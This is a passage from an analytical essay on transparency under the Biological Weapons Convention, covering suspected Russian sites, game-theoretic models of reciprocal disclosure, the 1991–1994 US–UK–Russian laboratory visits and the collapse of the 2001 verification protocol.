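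Russia's failure to report the site is harder to explain. In 2021 its defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, publicly endorsed the institute's renovation, yet the State Department says that Russia has never disclosed the institute's sites in its CBM reports. States are supposed to declare such a facility on Form A if it does substantial biodefence work, as Russia's own description implies it does. Russia could hardly plead secrecy about a project that its minister had publicised. The Lowy Institute notes that foreign inspectors who entered other Soviet laboratories in the 1990s never saw this one, so there are no findings from an earlier visit to consult.

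This evidence supports a question about one site, but every member has the duty that Russia appears to have neglected. NTI's *Russian Biological Facility Build-up Underscores Need for Enhanced Transparency* treats the expansion as a reason for greater openness. A government could agree and still want to start with Russia.

Reports about other Russian sites provide less evidence. RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets* links a facility on a closed island to an institute accused of developing weapons for the Russian military. In NV's *HUR*, a Ukrainian military intelligence official suggests that a laboratory complex on Lisiy Island may be doing weapons-related research. Ukraine is at war with Russia, and even its official said only "may". In autumn 2026, officials gave conflicting accounts of a death at a Russian plague research institute, according to Atlantic Council's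 *Five things to know about the death at Russia's anti-plague laboratory* (2026). The death is not evidence of a weapons programme, but the conflicting accounts are a reason to be cautious about official statements on Russian laboratories.

### Sanctions and funding bans

The United States has mostly used targeted measures to restrict money and trade, not to ask for information. On 1 May 2024 it imposed sanctions on three Russian government bodies it associated with chemical and biological weapons programmes, and on four companies that supported them. Under a separate authority, it sanctioned three more entities and two people for procuring items for Russian military institutes.

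The Chemical and Biological Weapons Control and Warfare Elimination Act of 1991 can force a US president to go further. Stricker writes that once the United States accepted a European finding against Russia in a chemical weapons case, the act might require the United States to make its own determination within 60 days, impose new sanctions and report to Congress.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. Such research could make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. The order therefore targeted countries under suspicion but also set a standard that any country might fail. A later president can revoke the order without Congress, but only Congress can repeal the 1991 act.

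Members of Congress have also sought more intelligence. An amendment drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June 2026 would require American officials to write an assessment of China's military use of biotechnology, including its potential to develop biological weapons. The amendment would not require China to disclose anything.

These measures may slow a weapons programme by making equipment and expertise harder to obtain, but there is little sign that they make states more open. The United States sanctioned the 48th Institute in 2021, according to The Geopost, and the renovation at Sergiev Posad was still under way in 2024. A funding ban may even leave outsiders knowing less, since laboratories usually have to tell foreign funders how they used their grants.

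### Where an inspection would find the most

Suppose that BWC members had inspectors, but only a few. One suspect state has a 20 per cent chance of running a hidden programme, and each of twenty other states has a 1 per cent chance. An inspection always finds a programme if there is one. With these invented numbers, inspecting the suspect state is twenty times as likely to find a programme as inspecting any one of the others, but inspecting only the suspect would miss any programme elsewhere.

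A visit to the suspect has a 20 per cent chance of finding a programme, compared with 1 per cent for a visit to any other state. If inspectors could make only one visit, they should make it there. If they drew lots among all 21 states, their chance of finding a programme would be less than 2 per cent.

The twenty other states together still matter as much as the suspect, because their expected number of hidden programmes is 20 × 0.01, or 0.2, the same as the suspect's. Inspectors who visited only the suspect would on average miss half of the hidden programmes. If the states act independently, there is about an 18 per cent chance that at least one of the twenty has a programme, which those inspectors would miss.

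Inspectors sometimes miss things, so they have reason to return after a clean visit. If each visit had only a 50 per cent chance of detecting a programme, one clean visit would reduce the probability that a suspected state had one from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent. That state would still be about eleven times as likely as any other to have a programme, and it would take five clean visits to bring the probability below 1 per cent. Repeated visits would probably reveal less than this calculation suggests, because a programme hidden well enough to escape detection on the first visit would have a good chance of escaping it on the next.

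So far the probabilities have stayed fixed, but states would react to the inspection policy. A government that knew inspectors would never visit could cheat without any risk of them finding out. If this raised the chance of a programme in each of the twenty states from 1 to 2 per cent, the expected number of programmes among them would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. That increase equals the expected number of programmes that a perfect inspection of the suspect would find.

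A small risk of inspection might prevent this. One extra visit a year, assigned by lot among the twenty, would give each state a 5 per cent chance of a visit in any year and about a 40 per cent chance of at least one over ten years. Regular visits might also lead the suspected state to give up a programme, or to move the work to a site the inspectors did not know about.

The result also depends on whether the 20 per cent figure is right. Analysts would have to estimate it from intelligence and past behaviour, and hostility towards the suspect could lead them to set it too high. If the true probability were 5 per cent, the suspect would still be the best choice for a single visit, but the other states would together have four times as many expected programmes as the suspect.

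### Accusers who judge their own case

In a targeted system, a powerful accuser can choose the suspects, hold the evidence and announce the verdict. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* requires the American compliance report to also assess how well the United States keeps its own commitments, so one government grades both itself and its rivals. *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) reported that the 2021 edition cleared the United States and faulted others. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, published by the Federation of American Scientists during the first Trump administration, criticized the report for offering little evidence.

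The findings have also changed in ways that the public cannot check. In 2005 the report named six countries as possessing or pursuing biological arms, according to the Arms Control Association. The 2025 edition has no biological finding on two of them, Cuba and Syria. The Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report* notes that in 2012 the department said it was unclear whether Russia had met its obligations. By 2021 the department had concluded that Russia "maintains an offensive BW program", a finding later quoted in a bill in the U.S. Congress. Russia may have changed, the intelligence may have improved, or Washington may have become more willing to make the accusation.

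Supporters of a harder line, like critics who think the findings too harsh, suspect that policy influences the findings. The Heritage Foundation accused the U.S. government of a long history of tolerating Russian violations. The Washington Times (2022) reported that two former State Department officials said the Biden administration had played down Chinese violations.

Defenders of the findings reply that governments cannot publish intelligence without exposing how they got it. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official, said that "massive quantities of high-quality intelligence" supported the finding on Russia, The Geopost reported. He may be right, but other governments would have to take his word for it. They have some reason to, because the United States accused the Soviet Union years before Moscow admitted anything, but American claims about Iraq's biological weapons before the 2003 invasion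 were wrong.

The department does not always choose the most damaging interpretation. It admits how little it knows about Iranian intentions, and in 2023 it declined to treat the origins of COVID-19 as a BWC compliance issue. But others still need evidence they can examine, however carefully the department words its judgments.

The satellite images are a more useful answer to the objection. Commercial companies took them, so Brazil or India could examine ten new buildings at Sergiev Posad-6 without relying on American intelligence. A question about those buildings would be much easier to defend than a general demand based on a classified annex. But this approach works best for suspicions about things visible from above, and a small programme inside an existing laboratory would leave little to photograph.

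### Gaps in democratic openness

Democracies have also concealed biological work. The United States left secret projects out of its annual reports before 2001, and Britain took twenty years to add its wartime livestock experiments to its own. Accused governments use this record in their defence. When The Washington Times asked about the American findings in 2022, the Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Pengyu said that China strictly fulfilled its obligations and called on the United States to detail its own "bio-military activities".

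Supporters of targeting reply that democracies are more likely to correct such omissions. American officials talked to reporters about the secret projects, and British officials reported their own government's mistake. Someone in Russia who made similar disclosures about the Soviet programme could face prosecution. This difference justifies giving more weight to an American or British report than to a Russian one.

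Domestic oversight does not justify exempting democracies from questions. The public learned of the secret American projects only through leaks. If domestic oversight is the standard, it should also apply to allies whose legislatures and newspapers do not scrutinise defence research. A government that overlooked those allies would be using oversight as an excuse to target its rivals.

Suspected states also need some way to clear themselves. The State Department says complete and consistent CBM reports from Iran might help clarify the country's activities. China does report every year, but American officials still object that it leaves out its military research on marine toxins and its past weapons programme. The objection may be fair, but unless the United States says what would satisfy it, China has little reason to expect a fuller report to change the finding.

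## The case for disclosure in exchange for disclosure

A government that demands more openness from China but offers nothing in return gives China little reason to comply. Supporters of a third approach argue that states open their military-linked laboratories when their rivals do the same, so governments should make the disclosure rule a bargain. Each side would name its sites or admit visitors only if the other did too. The bargain could work without trust if each side cared more about seeing its rival's laboratories than about hiding its own.

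### Two kinds of reciprocity

The political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished two kinds of reciprocity in *Reciprocity in international relations* (International Organization, 1986). In specific reciprocity, named partners exchange things of equal value, as when two countries agree to one visit each. In diffuse reciprocity, a state treats its partners as a group and does not insist on an equal return for each thing it gives. It follows a rule partly out of obligation and partly because the others generally follow it. *Who owes whom, how much, and when?* (2002) objects that scholars usually recognise only these two extremes. A state might, for instance, want a quick return but not insist on an equal one.

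A disclosure rule for every state needs diffuse reciprocity. The BWC's 189 members make 17,766 possible pairs, and nobody could negotiate a balanced exchange for each. Kiribati presumably has no biodefence laboratory to disclose in return for an account of the American ones. It can only file a short report and benefit from a system in which most members do the same. Keohane notes that this kind of cooperation depends on the group continuing to function, not on what any one partner does. The BWC group functions only partly, because many members do not report and most of those that do keep their reports from the public.

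Diffuse reciprocity is also hard to enforce because defectors are difficult to punish, which Keohane and the political scientist Robert Axelrod call the sanctioning problem. If one member stops reporting, the others cannot withhold their reports from it without also withholding them from one another. Public accounts make this worse, because a state that discloses nothing can still read them. Even the restricted reports are open to every member government, including those that have never filed any.

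With specific reciprocity, each side can stop when the other does. Keohane thought it suited cases in which norms of obligation are weak, as they usually are in world politics. Trade negotiators combine the two kinds of reciprocity. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, two countries bargain over a tariff and then extend the lower rate to the other members of the agreement. The equivalent for laboratories would be for two rivals to negotiate an exchange of disclosures and then publish it.

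### A game with two laboratories

Suppose two rival states each have one military-linked laboratory. Once a year, both states decide at the same time whether to disclose what their laboratories do. Each state gains 4 points from learning about the other's laboratory and loses 1 from exposing its own. The numbers are invented to illustrate a situation in which both states care more about learning than about secrecy.

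| | Rival discloses | Rival stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| **State discloses** | 3 for each | −1 for the state, 4 for the rival |
| **State stays secret** | 4 for the state, −1 for the rival | 0 for each |

If the game lasts only one round, it is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each state does better by staying secret whatever its rival does. Secrecy gets a state 4 instead of 3 if the rival discloses, and 0 instead of −1 if the rival stays secret. Both states therefore stay secret and get 0, although both would have got 3 if they had both disclosed.

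Repeating the exchange every year can change the result. Suppose each state follows a "grim trigger" strategy, disclosing every year until the other fails to and then staying secret for good. Let w be the value today of a gain of 1 next year. A state that keeps disclosing gets 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). A state that hides this year gets 4 now and nothing afterwards. Disclosure is at least as good if 3/(1 − w) ≥ 4, so w must be at least 0.25.

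That is a low threshold, and most governments probably care about next year more than that. But w also reflects the chance that the exchange will last another year. If it has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing every year for unrelated reasons, w cannot be higher than 0.5. The punishment could also be milder. If both sides stayed secret for one year after a lapse and then resumed disclosure, a w of one third would be enough. This rule would suit annual reports, which many states file late without meaning any harm.

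A bigger difficulty is that each side has to notice when the other holds something back. Britain's livestock experiments stayed out of its reports for twenty years. If a state could hide its work from its rival for that long, it would collect 4 in each of those years, and w would have to be about 0.93 to deter it. A bargain over laboratories therefore needs some means of checking, or has to cover matters where a false answer would soon be discovered, such as the number of buildings on a site.

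A fixed end date also weakens the incentive to disclose. If both states know which year is the last, neither has a reason to disclose in that year. Neither then has anything to lose by hiding in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Keohane points out that this result depends on perfect information, and that a little uncertainty about the other side can make reciprocity rational again. Even so, negotiators would do better to agree on an open-ended exchange than on a three-year trial.

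### When one side has more to lose

Now suppose that one state would lose 5 from exposure, perhaps because its laboratory is on a base with other secrets. Mutual openness is still worth 3 to its rival, but only 4 − 5, or −1, to the exposed state. That state therefore prefers mutual secrecy, which is worth 0. Giving more weight to future years would not change its preference, because it would lose 1 in every year of the exchange.

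Openness still gives the two states a combined gain of 2, so the rival can compensate the exposed state for it. Yearly compensation worth more than 1 but less than 3 would leave both better off than under secrecy. The rival could offer money, vaccines, equipment, relief from sanctions or access to more of its own sites. Some of these offers might cause resentment, since members can already claim help with peaceful biology under Article X.

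The new deal is more fragile than the old one. Suppose the rival pays 2 each year, but only after seeing the disclosure. Each state then gains 1 a year by keeping the bargain, but could gain 4 once by reading the other's account while hiding its own work. For the bargain to last, both must value next year's gains at least 0.75 times as much as this year's, and no other payment would let both keep the bargain with a lower weight. Payments also encourage exaggeration, because only the exposed state knows how much exposure would harm it. A state that would lose 1 may claim that it would lose 5.

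Managed access, which lets a host shield unrelated secrets during an inspection, might reduce the loss from disclosure. If covering some equipment cut the exposed state's loss from 5 to 3, mutual openness would leave it with a net gain of 1 without any payment, provided that the inspectors still learned as much. But the host might cover what the inspectors had come to see.

### Why some demands get nowhere

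The game helps explain why a state that already publishes everything has little left to trade. Its rival gets 4 by reading the published account and staying secret, and would drop to 3 by disclosing in return. The open state could threaten to stop publishing, but few would believe the threat if its own law required publication. To get its rival to disclose, it would have to offer something other than information.

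Expecting to bargain over disclosure gives governments a reason to hold information back. A state might leave a few laboratories undeclared so that it has something to concede. Arthur Dunkel, then head of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, described the same temptation in trade in a 1984 lecture that Keohane quotes. "It may pay to postpone one's liberalization", he said, if that induces other countries to bring theirs forward.

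A state that demands disclosure without offering any in return usually gets no answer. The state that responds loses 1 and learns nothing, so it is better off ignoring the request. This may help explain why China did not appear for its 2020 video conference with American officials. It also suggests that the demand China and Russia made in October 2021 was unlikely to open many American laboratories. States do respond when silence would harm them more than an answer would. The Security Council put Iraq in that position in 1991, and the New York Times did the same to the Pentagon ten years later.

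Two states can also allow the same number of visits and give up different amounts. If the United States and Russia agreed to one visit each, with the same number of inspectors and the same notice, the Americans might offer a contractor's laboratory in Ohio and the Russians Sergiev Posad-6. The terms would be equal, but the Russian general staff would see itself as giving up far more. The American contractor might reply that it had commercial secrets to protect and the Russian ministry did not. Each side is likely to overvalue its own concession, so counting visits will rarely settle whether an exchange is fair.

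### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains these drawbacks more generally, arguing that the information that reassures a rival may also help it to attack. In the paper's model, one state can arm in secret and another can monitor it. The transparency requirement is that monitoring makes detection likely enough to deter the first state from cheating. The security requirement is that monitoring does not give the second state such a military advantage that it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. The first requirement sets a minimum level of openness and the second a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, the two states cannot make a deal, even though both would gain from one.

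In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspectors learned only whether the host was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the host could allow more access until detection was likely enough. They therefore attribute the rarity of arms control less to distrust than to what else inspectors learn. Their online appendix extends the main results to cases where both rivals can arm, which is closer to the position of two states with military laboratories.

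The problem in Coe and Vaynman's model is harder to solve than the one in the two-laboratory game. In the game, the exposed state lost 5, but its rival gained no military advantage, so a payment could make up for the loss. In the model, the host suffers because its rival can use the information. A rival that saw a chance to attack might stop paying after the host had already given its secrets away. Side payments can make up for embarrassment or lost commercial secrets, but they are a poor remedy for military weakness.

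Of their examples, Iraq comes closest to biology. After the 1991 Gulf War it hid most of its biological weapons programme for years. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies continued to conclude, almost entirely by presumption, that Iraq was pursuing forbidden weapons. Iraq had obstructed inspectors both when it had a programme to hide and when it did not, so a refusal to open a laboratory is weaker evidence of guilt than it looks.

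### How far this applies to biology

According to Coe and Vaynman, a weapon needs more intrusive inspection if it is small, if a state can make it quickly and at many sites, and if the work resembles civilian activity. Biological weapons fit this description well. Their argument that inspection exposes some states more than others also applies. In a country with a free press, where civilian firms own the relevant sites, inspectors learn little that outsiders could not find out anyway. In a closed country where the army owns the sites, they might notice corruption, discontent among officers or the poor condition of other weapons. The governments that others most want to inspect may therefore have the most to lose from inspection, whether or not they are breaking the treaty.

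The danger of attack is a weaker argument for secrecy at laboratories than at missile bases. Other states often know where a military laboratory is, and knowing its floor plan would seldom decide a war. Visitors could do more harm by learning which diseases a country cannot protect its soldiers against. In 2001, American officials worried about exposing such weaknesses. But much of that information is in research records, which a host could withhold while still showing visitors the rooms. At a civilian laboratory with one defence contract and no other military secrets nearby, the risk may be small.

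The more serious difference is that monitoring in the model can miss cheating but never makes an innocent state look guilty, whereas biological inspectors could easily do both. Inspectors who came across the model bomb and the Nevada plant that the United States built in secret would have had reason to report a weapons programme. States might therefore fail to reach a deal on biology even if openness carried no military risk, because no amount of access would settle what the work was for. A ban on every suspicious activity would be easier to check, but it would stop useful medicine. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this general dilemma for states that want to restrain a military technology without losing its civilian uses.

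The timing of a bargain may also matter more than its terms. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) finds that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible between adversaries. Such a change preceded Yeltsin's 1992 admission about the Soviet weapons programme and the visits that Russia then exchanged with the United States and Britain.

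### Nixon's renunciation of 1969

A state could open up first, without bargaining, and hope that others follow. President Richard Nixon did something similar on 25 November 1969, when he ended the American offensive biological weapons programme without asking for anything in return. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, he also backed a British draft treaty that only Canada had supported until then, and said he hoped other nations would do the same. The formal order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renamed what remained of the programme "The Biological Research Program". In a written statement, Nixon (1969) said the decision would not leave the country open to surprise by a less scrupulous enemy, because American intelligence would keep watching.

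The United States disposed of its biological agents and munitions over the next few years in front of American and foreign reporters. In August 1972 it hosted four Soviet officials, led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, at former weapons buildings that it was converting into cancer laboratories. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial.

By then Soviet leaders had decided to do the opposite and build a new, much larger programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. A Virtual Biosecurity Center op-ed, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, puts the Central Committee's approval at the very end of that period. The Soviet Union signed the treaty a few months later, in April 1972.

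Zilinskas names distrust of Nixon's announcement as one of the causes. Former Soviet weapons scientists recalled compulsory briefings at which the KGB told them that the United States was still doing offensive research. The Soviets claimed that the Americans had moved the work to universities and companies, which no tour of an old army building could disprove. Open publication may have added to the suspicion. In 1970 a US Army journal printed a speculative article about future biological weapons. A Soviet military journal would rarely have printed such an article without official approval, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers probably assumed that the American one had been approved too.

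The false belief may have had large consequences. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their history of the Soviet programme, link the belief to increased production of an anthrax weapon. American deception may have contributed. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asks whether US intelligence was "a little too clever" in misleading the Soviets. A government that sets a public example while secretly feeding its rival false information can hardly expect the rival to follow that example.

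But Moscow might have expanded its programme even if it had believed Nixon. Zilinskas is sure the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the American programme was over. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for modern genetics, and reportedly said party leaders would pay for one weapon but not for ten drugs. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had to defend it against colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. A big military project may also have helped Leonid Brezhnev answer critics of his friendlier policy towards Washington. It is uncertain how much each cause mattered, because the Soviet documents are still secret and the scientists who later talked were not senior enough to know how the leadership decided.

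The Soviet response fits the single-round game, since Nixon's decision did not depend on anything Moscow did. But it was not a clean test of openness, because Nixon gave up weapons, not the secrecy of defensive laboratories. American officials also thought the weapons had little military value, so giving them up was weak evidence of good faith. Their low value also meant that the decision made sense for the United States even though the Soviet Union did not follow. Had Nixon waited for Soviet inspections, the United States might have kept an unwanted arsenal for another twenty years.

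The treaty that followed is hard to explain with Coe and Vaynman's theory. They expect states to do without inspections only if they can monitor one another well enough from outside, as the great powers could with large warships between the world wars. In 1972 no government could monitor biological weapons that way. Yet the American and Soviet negotiators dropped the British draft's provisions for on-site verification, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center, and states still signed. The theory better explains what happened afterwards. The United States had little temptation to cheat, while the Soviet Union, which was more tempted and had little fear of detection, broke the treaty until its own collapse.

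### What two rivals can leave out

Reciprocity can also give states an excuse for secrecy. Even in the repeated game, two states that each expect the other to stay secretive will both do so, because neither gains by disclosing alone. Each can then truthfully say that it would open its laboratories if its rival did. A government that refused to file its annual report until Russia or the United States reported more fully would be using its rival's conduct to excuse its own neglect, and would deprive all the other members of information.

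A successful bargain could leave those members no better informed. Two governments might visit each other's laboratories, exchange lists of sites in confidence and publish nothing. Each would get its 3, while the other 187 members, the people living near the laboratories and any country that hosted one would learn nothing. An accident at a laboratory can harm people in states that had no part in the deal, but the game's payoffs leave them out. Two rivals can also turn down an exchange that would have greatly benefited everyone else, so other states might do well to contribute to the side payment.

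The two governments could publish what they exchanged, but an American account would then expose weaknesses to China, North Korea and terrorists as well as to Russia. If publication increased the harm of exposure from 1 to more than 4, states that would have accepted a private exchange would refuse a public one. They might still agree to publish the names, sponsors and general purpose of the laboratories while keeping the technical details between themselves.

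## Two earlier attempts: reciprocal visits with Russia and the 2001 treaty protocol

Governments have tried a bargain between rivals and a rule for every state, and both failed. Between 1991 and 1994 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, later Russia, inspected one another's biological sites. From 1995 to 2001, members of the BWC negotiated a protocol that would have obliged the states joining it to declare certain laboratories and admit inspectors. The first attempt contributed to the failure of the second, because Russian visits to two American drug plants in 1994 helped turn the drug industry against the protocol.

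### The visits of 1991

Vladimir Pasechnik, a research director in the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in late 1989. American and British intelligence agencies had suspected such a programme for years, but David Kelly (2002), in *The Trilateral Agreement*, writes that only Pasechnik's evidence got the attention of senior policymakers. President George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who in 1990 invited the two countries to visit sites belonging to Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation where Pasechnik had worked. Kelly, a British government microbiologist, took part in all the visits that followed. Outsiders could not check his account against the official reports, which were still classified when he wrote.

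Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, recalls in *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) that he was an army colonel but never wore his uniform. He had one identity document showing his rank and another describing him as a civilian employee. Soviet officials had deliberately blurred the distinction between civilian and military sites, which later agreements would treat differently.

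Gorbachev's invitation came without conditions. By late 1990, before any inspectors had arrived, Soviet negotiators were saying they expected return visits. Kelly thinks this helped Moscow present the inspections at home and win over laboratory directors who were shocked at having to admit foreigners. Reciprocity therefore probably made the inspections easier to carry out, although it did not produce the invitation. Long negotiations over team size, access, recording and even vaccinations gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up the buildings and prepare cover stories.

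The American and British team visited four institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of parts of the main research building. At Koltsovo, technical staff acknowledged smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said test chambers were for agricultural projects. Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, told Congress that the weapons programme was still running at the time and that the Soviets had covered up the evidence as best they could.

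A Soviet team went to the United States that December and did not ask to visit Britain. Kelly describes three of the four sites it chose as military sites that had contributed to the American weapons programme before 1969. The fourth belonged to a contractor that supplied vaccines to the armed forces. The visitors saw dilapidated bunkers and derelict production lines at Pine Bluff, in Arkansas, and partly dismantled test chambers at Fort Detrick, in Maryland. They also saw a working test ground at Dugway, in Utah, which Kelly says was for defensive work connected with the 1991 Gulf War.

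The Soviet side claimed that the United States had mothballed its weapons capability. Kelly dismisses this as an obvious attempt to match the accusations against Moscow. Most of what he describes fits a programme that had ended two decades earlier, although the visitors had to accept an American explanation of the working test ground's purpose. The claim is also poor evidence of what the visitors believed, since a government accused of running an illegal programme had good reason to accuse its rival of keeping one in reserve. Alibek, who took part in the visits on the Soviet side, defected in 1992 and then confirmed to his former adversaries that Soviet officials had deceived the inspectors.

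### The Joint Statement of September 1992

After the Soviet Union broke up, new information from defectors led Britain and the United States to press the Russian government again. Senior officials from the three countries met in Moscow and agreed a Joint Statement, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992). Russia said it had ended offensive research and halved the staff of its military biological programmes. It agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with unrestricted access, sampling, interviews and recording. Comparable visits to American and British sites would follow.

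The terms for military sites were much weaker. The three governments agreed only to set up a working group on visits "on a reciprocal basis". Russia would open its civilian sites first, but no government had to open a military site until all three had settled the terms. *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992) quotes an official as saying that the United States would accept Russian visits to its civilian laboratories only if the first visits in Russia went well.

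The Joint Statement also proposed regular reports on biological research to each country's legislature and public. This could have produced public accounts of military-linked laboratories in all three countries, but Kelly writes that the idea came to nothing because negotiators were soon preoccupied with access to military sites.

The first test was a Russian inquiry into Pasechnik's former institute in November 1992, with American and British observers. The observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian academics in charge watched. The inquiry found nothing improper in the institute's current work, but the observers were frustrated by the inquiry's superficiality and by the work continuing at the institute.

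### Eight visits on each side

| Date | Host | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Soviet Union | Institutes at Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad |
| December 1991 | United States | Dugway, Fort Detrick, Pine Bluff and a vaccine contractor at Swiftwater |
| October 1993 | Russia | Veterinary institute at Pokrov and chemical plant at Berdsk |
| January 1994 | Russia | Chemical plant at Omutninsk and, for the second time, Obolensk |
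| February 1994 | United States | Pfizer sites at Vigo and Groton, and an animal disease laboratory on Plum Island |
| March 1994 | Britain | Evans Medical, Liverpool |

Apart from the inquiry, the Soviet Union and Russia hosted eight visits, and the United States and Britain together also hosted eight. But the Americans had opened military sites, and the Russians had not. The three governments also hadn't agreed on how to count the visits. If each country was supposed to host the same number, Britain still had most of its visits left to host.

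A limit of four Russian sites in the second round also restricted what the inspectors could see. The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations of concern, but Russia defined a site by legal ownership rather than by its perimeter. It would admit the inspectors to those organisations only if they gave up a visit elsewhere. The teams still found evidence of suspect activity since 1975 at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, including hardened production buildings and more containment than the current work needed.

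The Russians found much less on their visits. At Vigo, in Indiana, they saw the remains of a weapons plant from the Second World War. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets there and at Groton, in Connecticut, that it let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits probably hadn't harmed the company's interests, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry. In Liverpool, the Russians suspected Evans Medical of making anthrax, but it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. With help from government advisers, the company gave the visitors access and handled their questions comfortably.

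### How the exchange stalled

The three governments reviewed the visits in London in April 1994. Britain and the United States gave a confidential account of their old weapons programmes, but Russia gave none. New rules limited each visit to two days and required both sides to agree on its objectives. Russia presented its history in Moscow that October, but its partners thought the account fell far short of theirs. The three also disagreed about access to military sites and to laboratories in other countries. The last step Kelly records is an April 1996 letter from the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, to the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, who did not reply.

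No Western team inspected the Russian defence ministry's biological sites. Alibek named four of them to Congress, including Sergiev Posad, where satellites later photographed the new buildings. He and Kelly differ on how much the inspectors missed. Alibek said Biopreparat had more than half of the programme's staff and facilities, while Kelly described it as peripheral. By either account, the exchange left out a large part of the programme.

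Kelly blames reciprocity for much of this. The Americans and British wanted to investigate evidence of a treaty violation, a naturally one-sided task. Reciprocity let Russia answer each new request with a demand for a visit of its own and divert attention to Western companies. The arrangement would also have become harder to sustain as it grew. Alibek said he was responsible for about 40 Biopreparat facilities. Inspecting them all at four a round would have taken ten rounds, and the Americans and British would have had to offer 40 sites in return.

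Unlike the states in the two-laboratory game, Russia seemed to gain little from the exchange. A ruined wartime factory and a vaccine packager were probably worth little to Russian intelligence, so the threat of losing access to more such sites was weak. Negotiators gave little attention to benefits that might have mattered more to Russia, such as help converting its weapons plants.

Still, Kelly concedes that reciprocity kept the process going. He thinks tougher negotiators might have resisted Russia's unfounded counter-accusations, but it is hard to see why Moscow would have accepted years of one-way inspections. Unlike Iraq, Russia could have vetoed any Security Council order imposing them.

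Funding later secured more access to laboratories than reciprocal visits had. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* reports that more than forty biological centres in the former Soviet Union have taken part in cooperative projects with the United States since 1995. These projects funded scientists and let Americans get to know the laboratories. But grant holders can still choose what to show visitors, and Kelly found that such programmes rarely revealed much about past weapons work.

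### From 21 possible measures to a draft protocol

While the three powers were exchanging visits, the other BWC members were considering a system that would cover every member. At the 1991 review conference the United States blocked negotiations on verification, arguing that no international system could verify compliance, and agreed only to a technical study. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 to carry it out. Its *Report* (1993) evaluated 21 measures, including satellite surveillance, declarations, interviews, sampling and continuous monitoring.

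The experts agreed that no single measure could reliably distinguish permitted from prohibited work, but that some combinations could provide useful information. They also discussed two trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine plant and one by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The countries reported that inspectors had not compromised commercial secrets. But these were friendly trials, whereas Pfizer would be dealing with Russian officials.

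In 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group to prepare a legally binding agreement. Its mandate covered compliance and confidence-building measures, but also definitions of the treaty's terms, which Russia wanted, and peaceful cooperation under Article X, which developing countries wanted. Ward (2004), deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, calls the last two "Trojan horses" in *The BWC Protocol* and thinks the mandate doomed the talks from the start.

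At first the United States and Russia appeared to support the project. In September 1998, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin expressed strong support for the group's aims in their *Joint Statement on a Protocol to the Convention* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1998). By 2001 the working draft was still full of bracketed alternatives, so the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, wrote a 218-page compromise text.

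Under Tóth's text, members would have had to declare the laboratories and programmes most relevant to the treaty, including certain biodefence facilities. Staff of a new international organisation would have analysed the declarations and visited declared sites chosen at random. If a declaration looked wrong or incomplete, they could have asked the state to clarify it, first in writing, then at a meeting and, if necessary, through a visit. A member that suspected a breach could have requested an investigation of a facility, or a field investigation after a suspicious outbreak or alleged attack.

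Under the protocol, most declared sites would rarely have seen an inspector. Pearson, Dando and Sims, three British academics who supported the protocol, assume in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001) that members would declare about 2,500 facilities and that random visits would reach 3.6 per cent of them a year. That is 90 visits a year, or one per facility every 28 years on average. They point out that members of the chemical weapons treaty accepted an even lower rate for its largest class of plants.

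### The American objections and the replies

By 25 July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had endorsed Tóth's text as the basis for a final agreement. That day, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the United States was "unable to support the current text, even with changes". *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001) gives his reasons. According to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, a senior official said that Washington's review had found 37 problems with the text.

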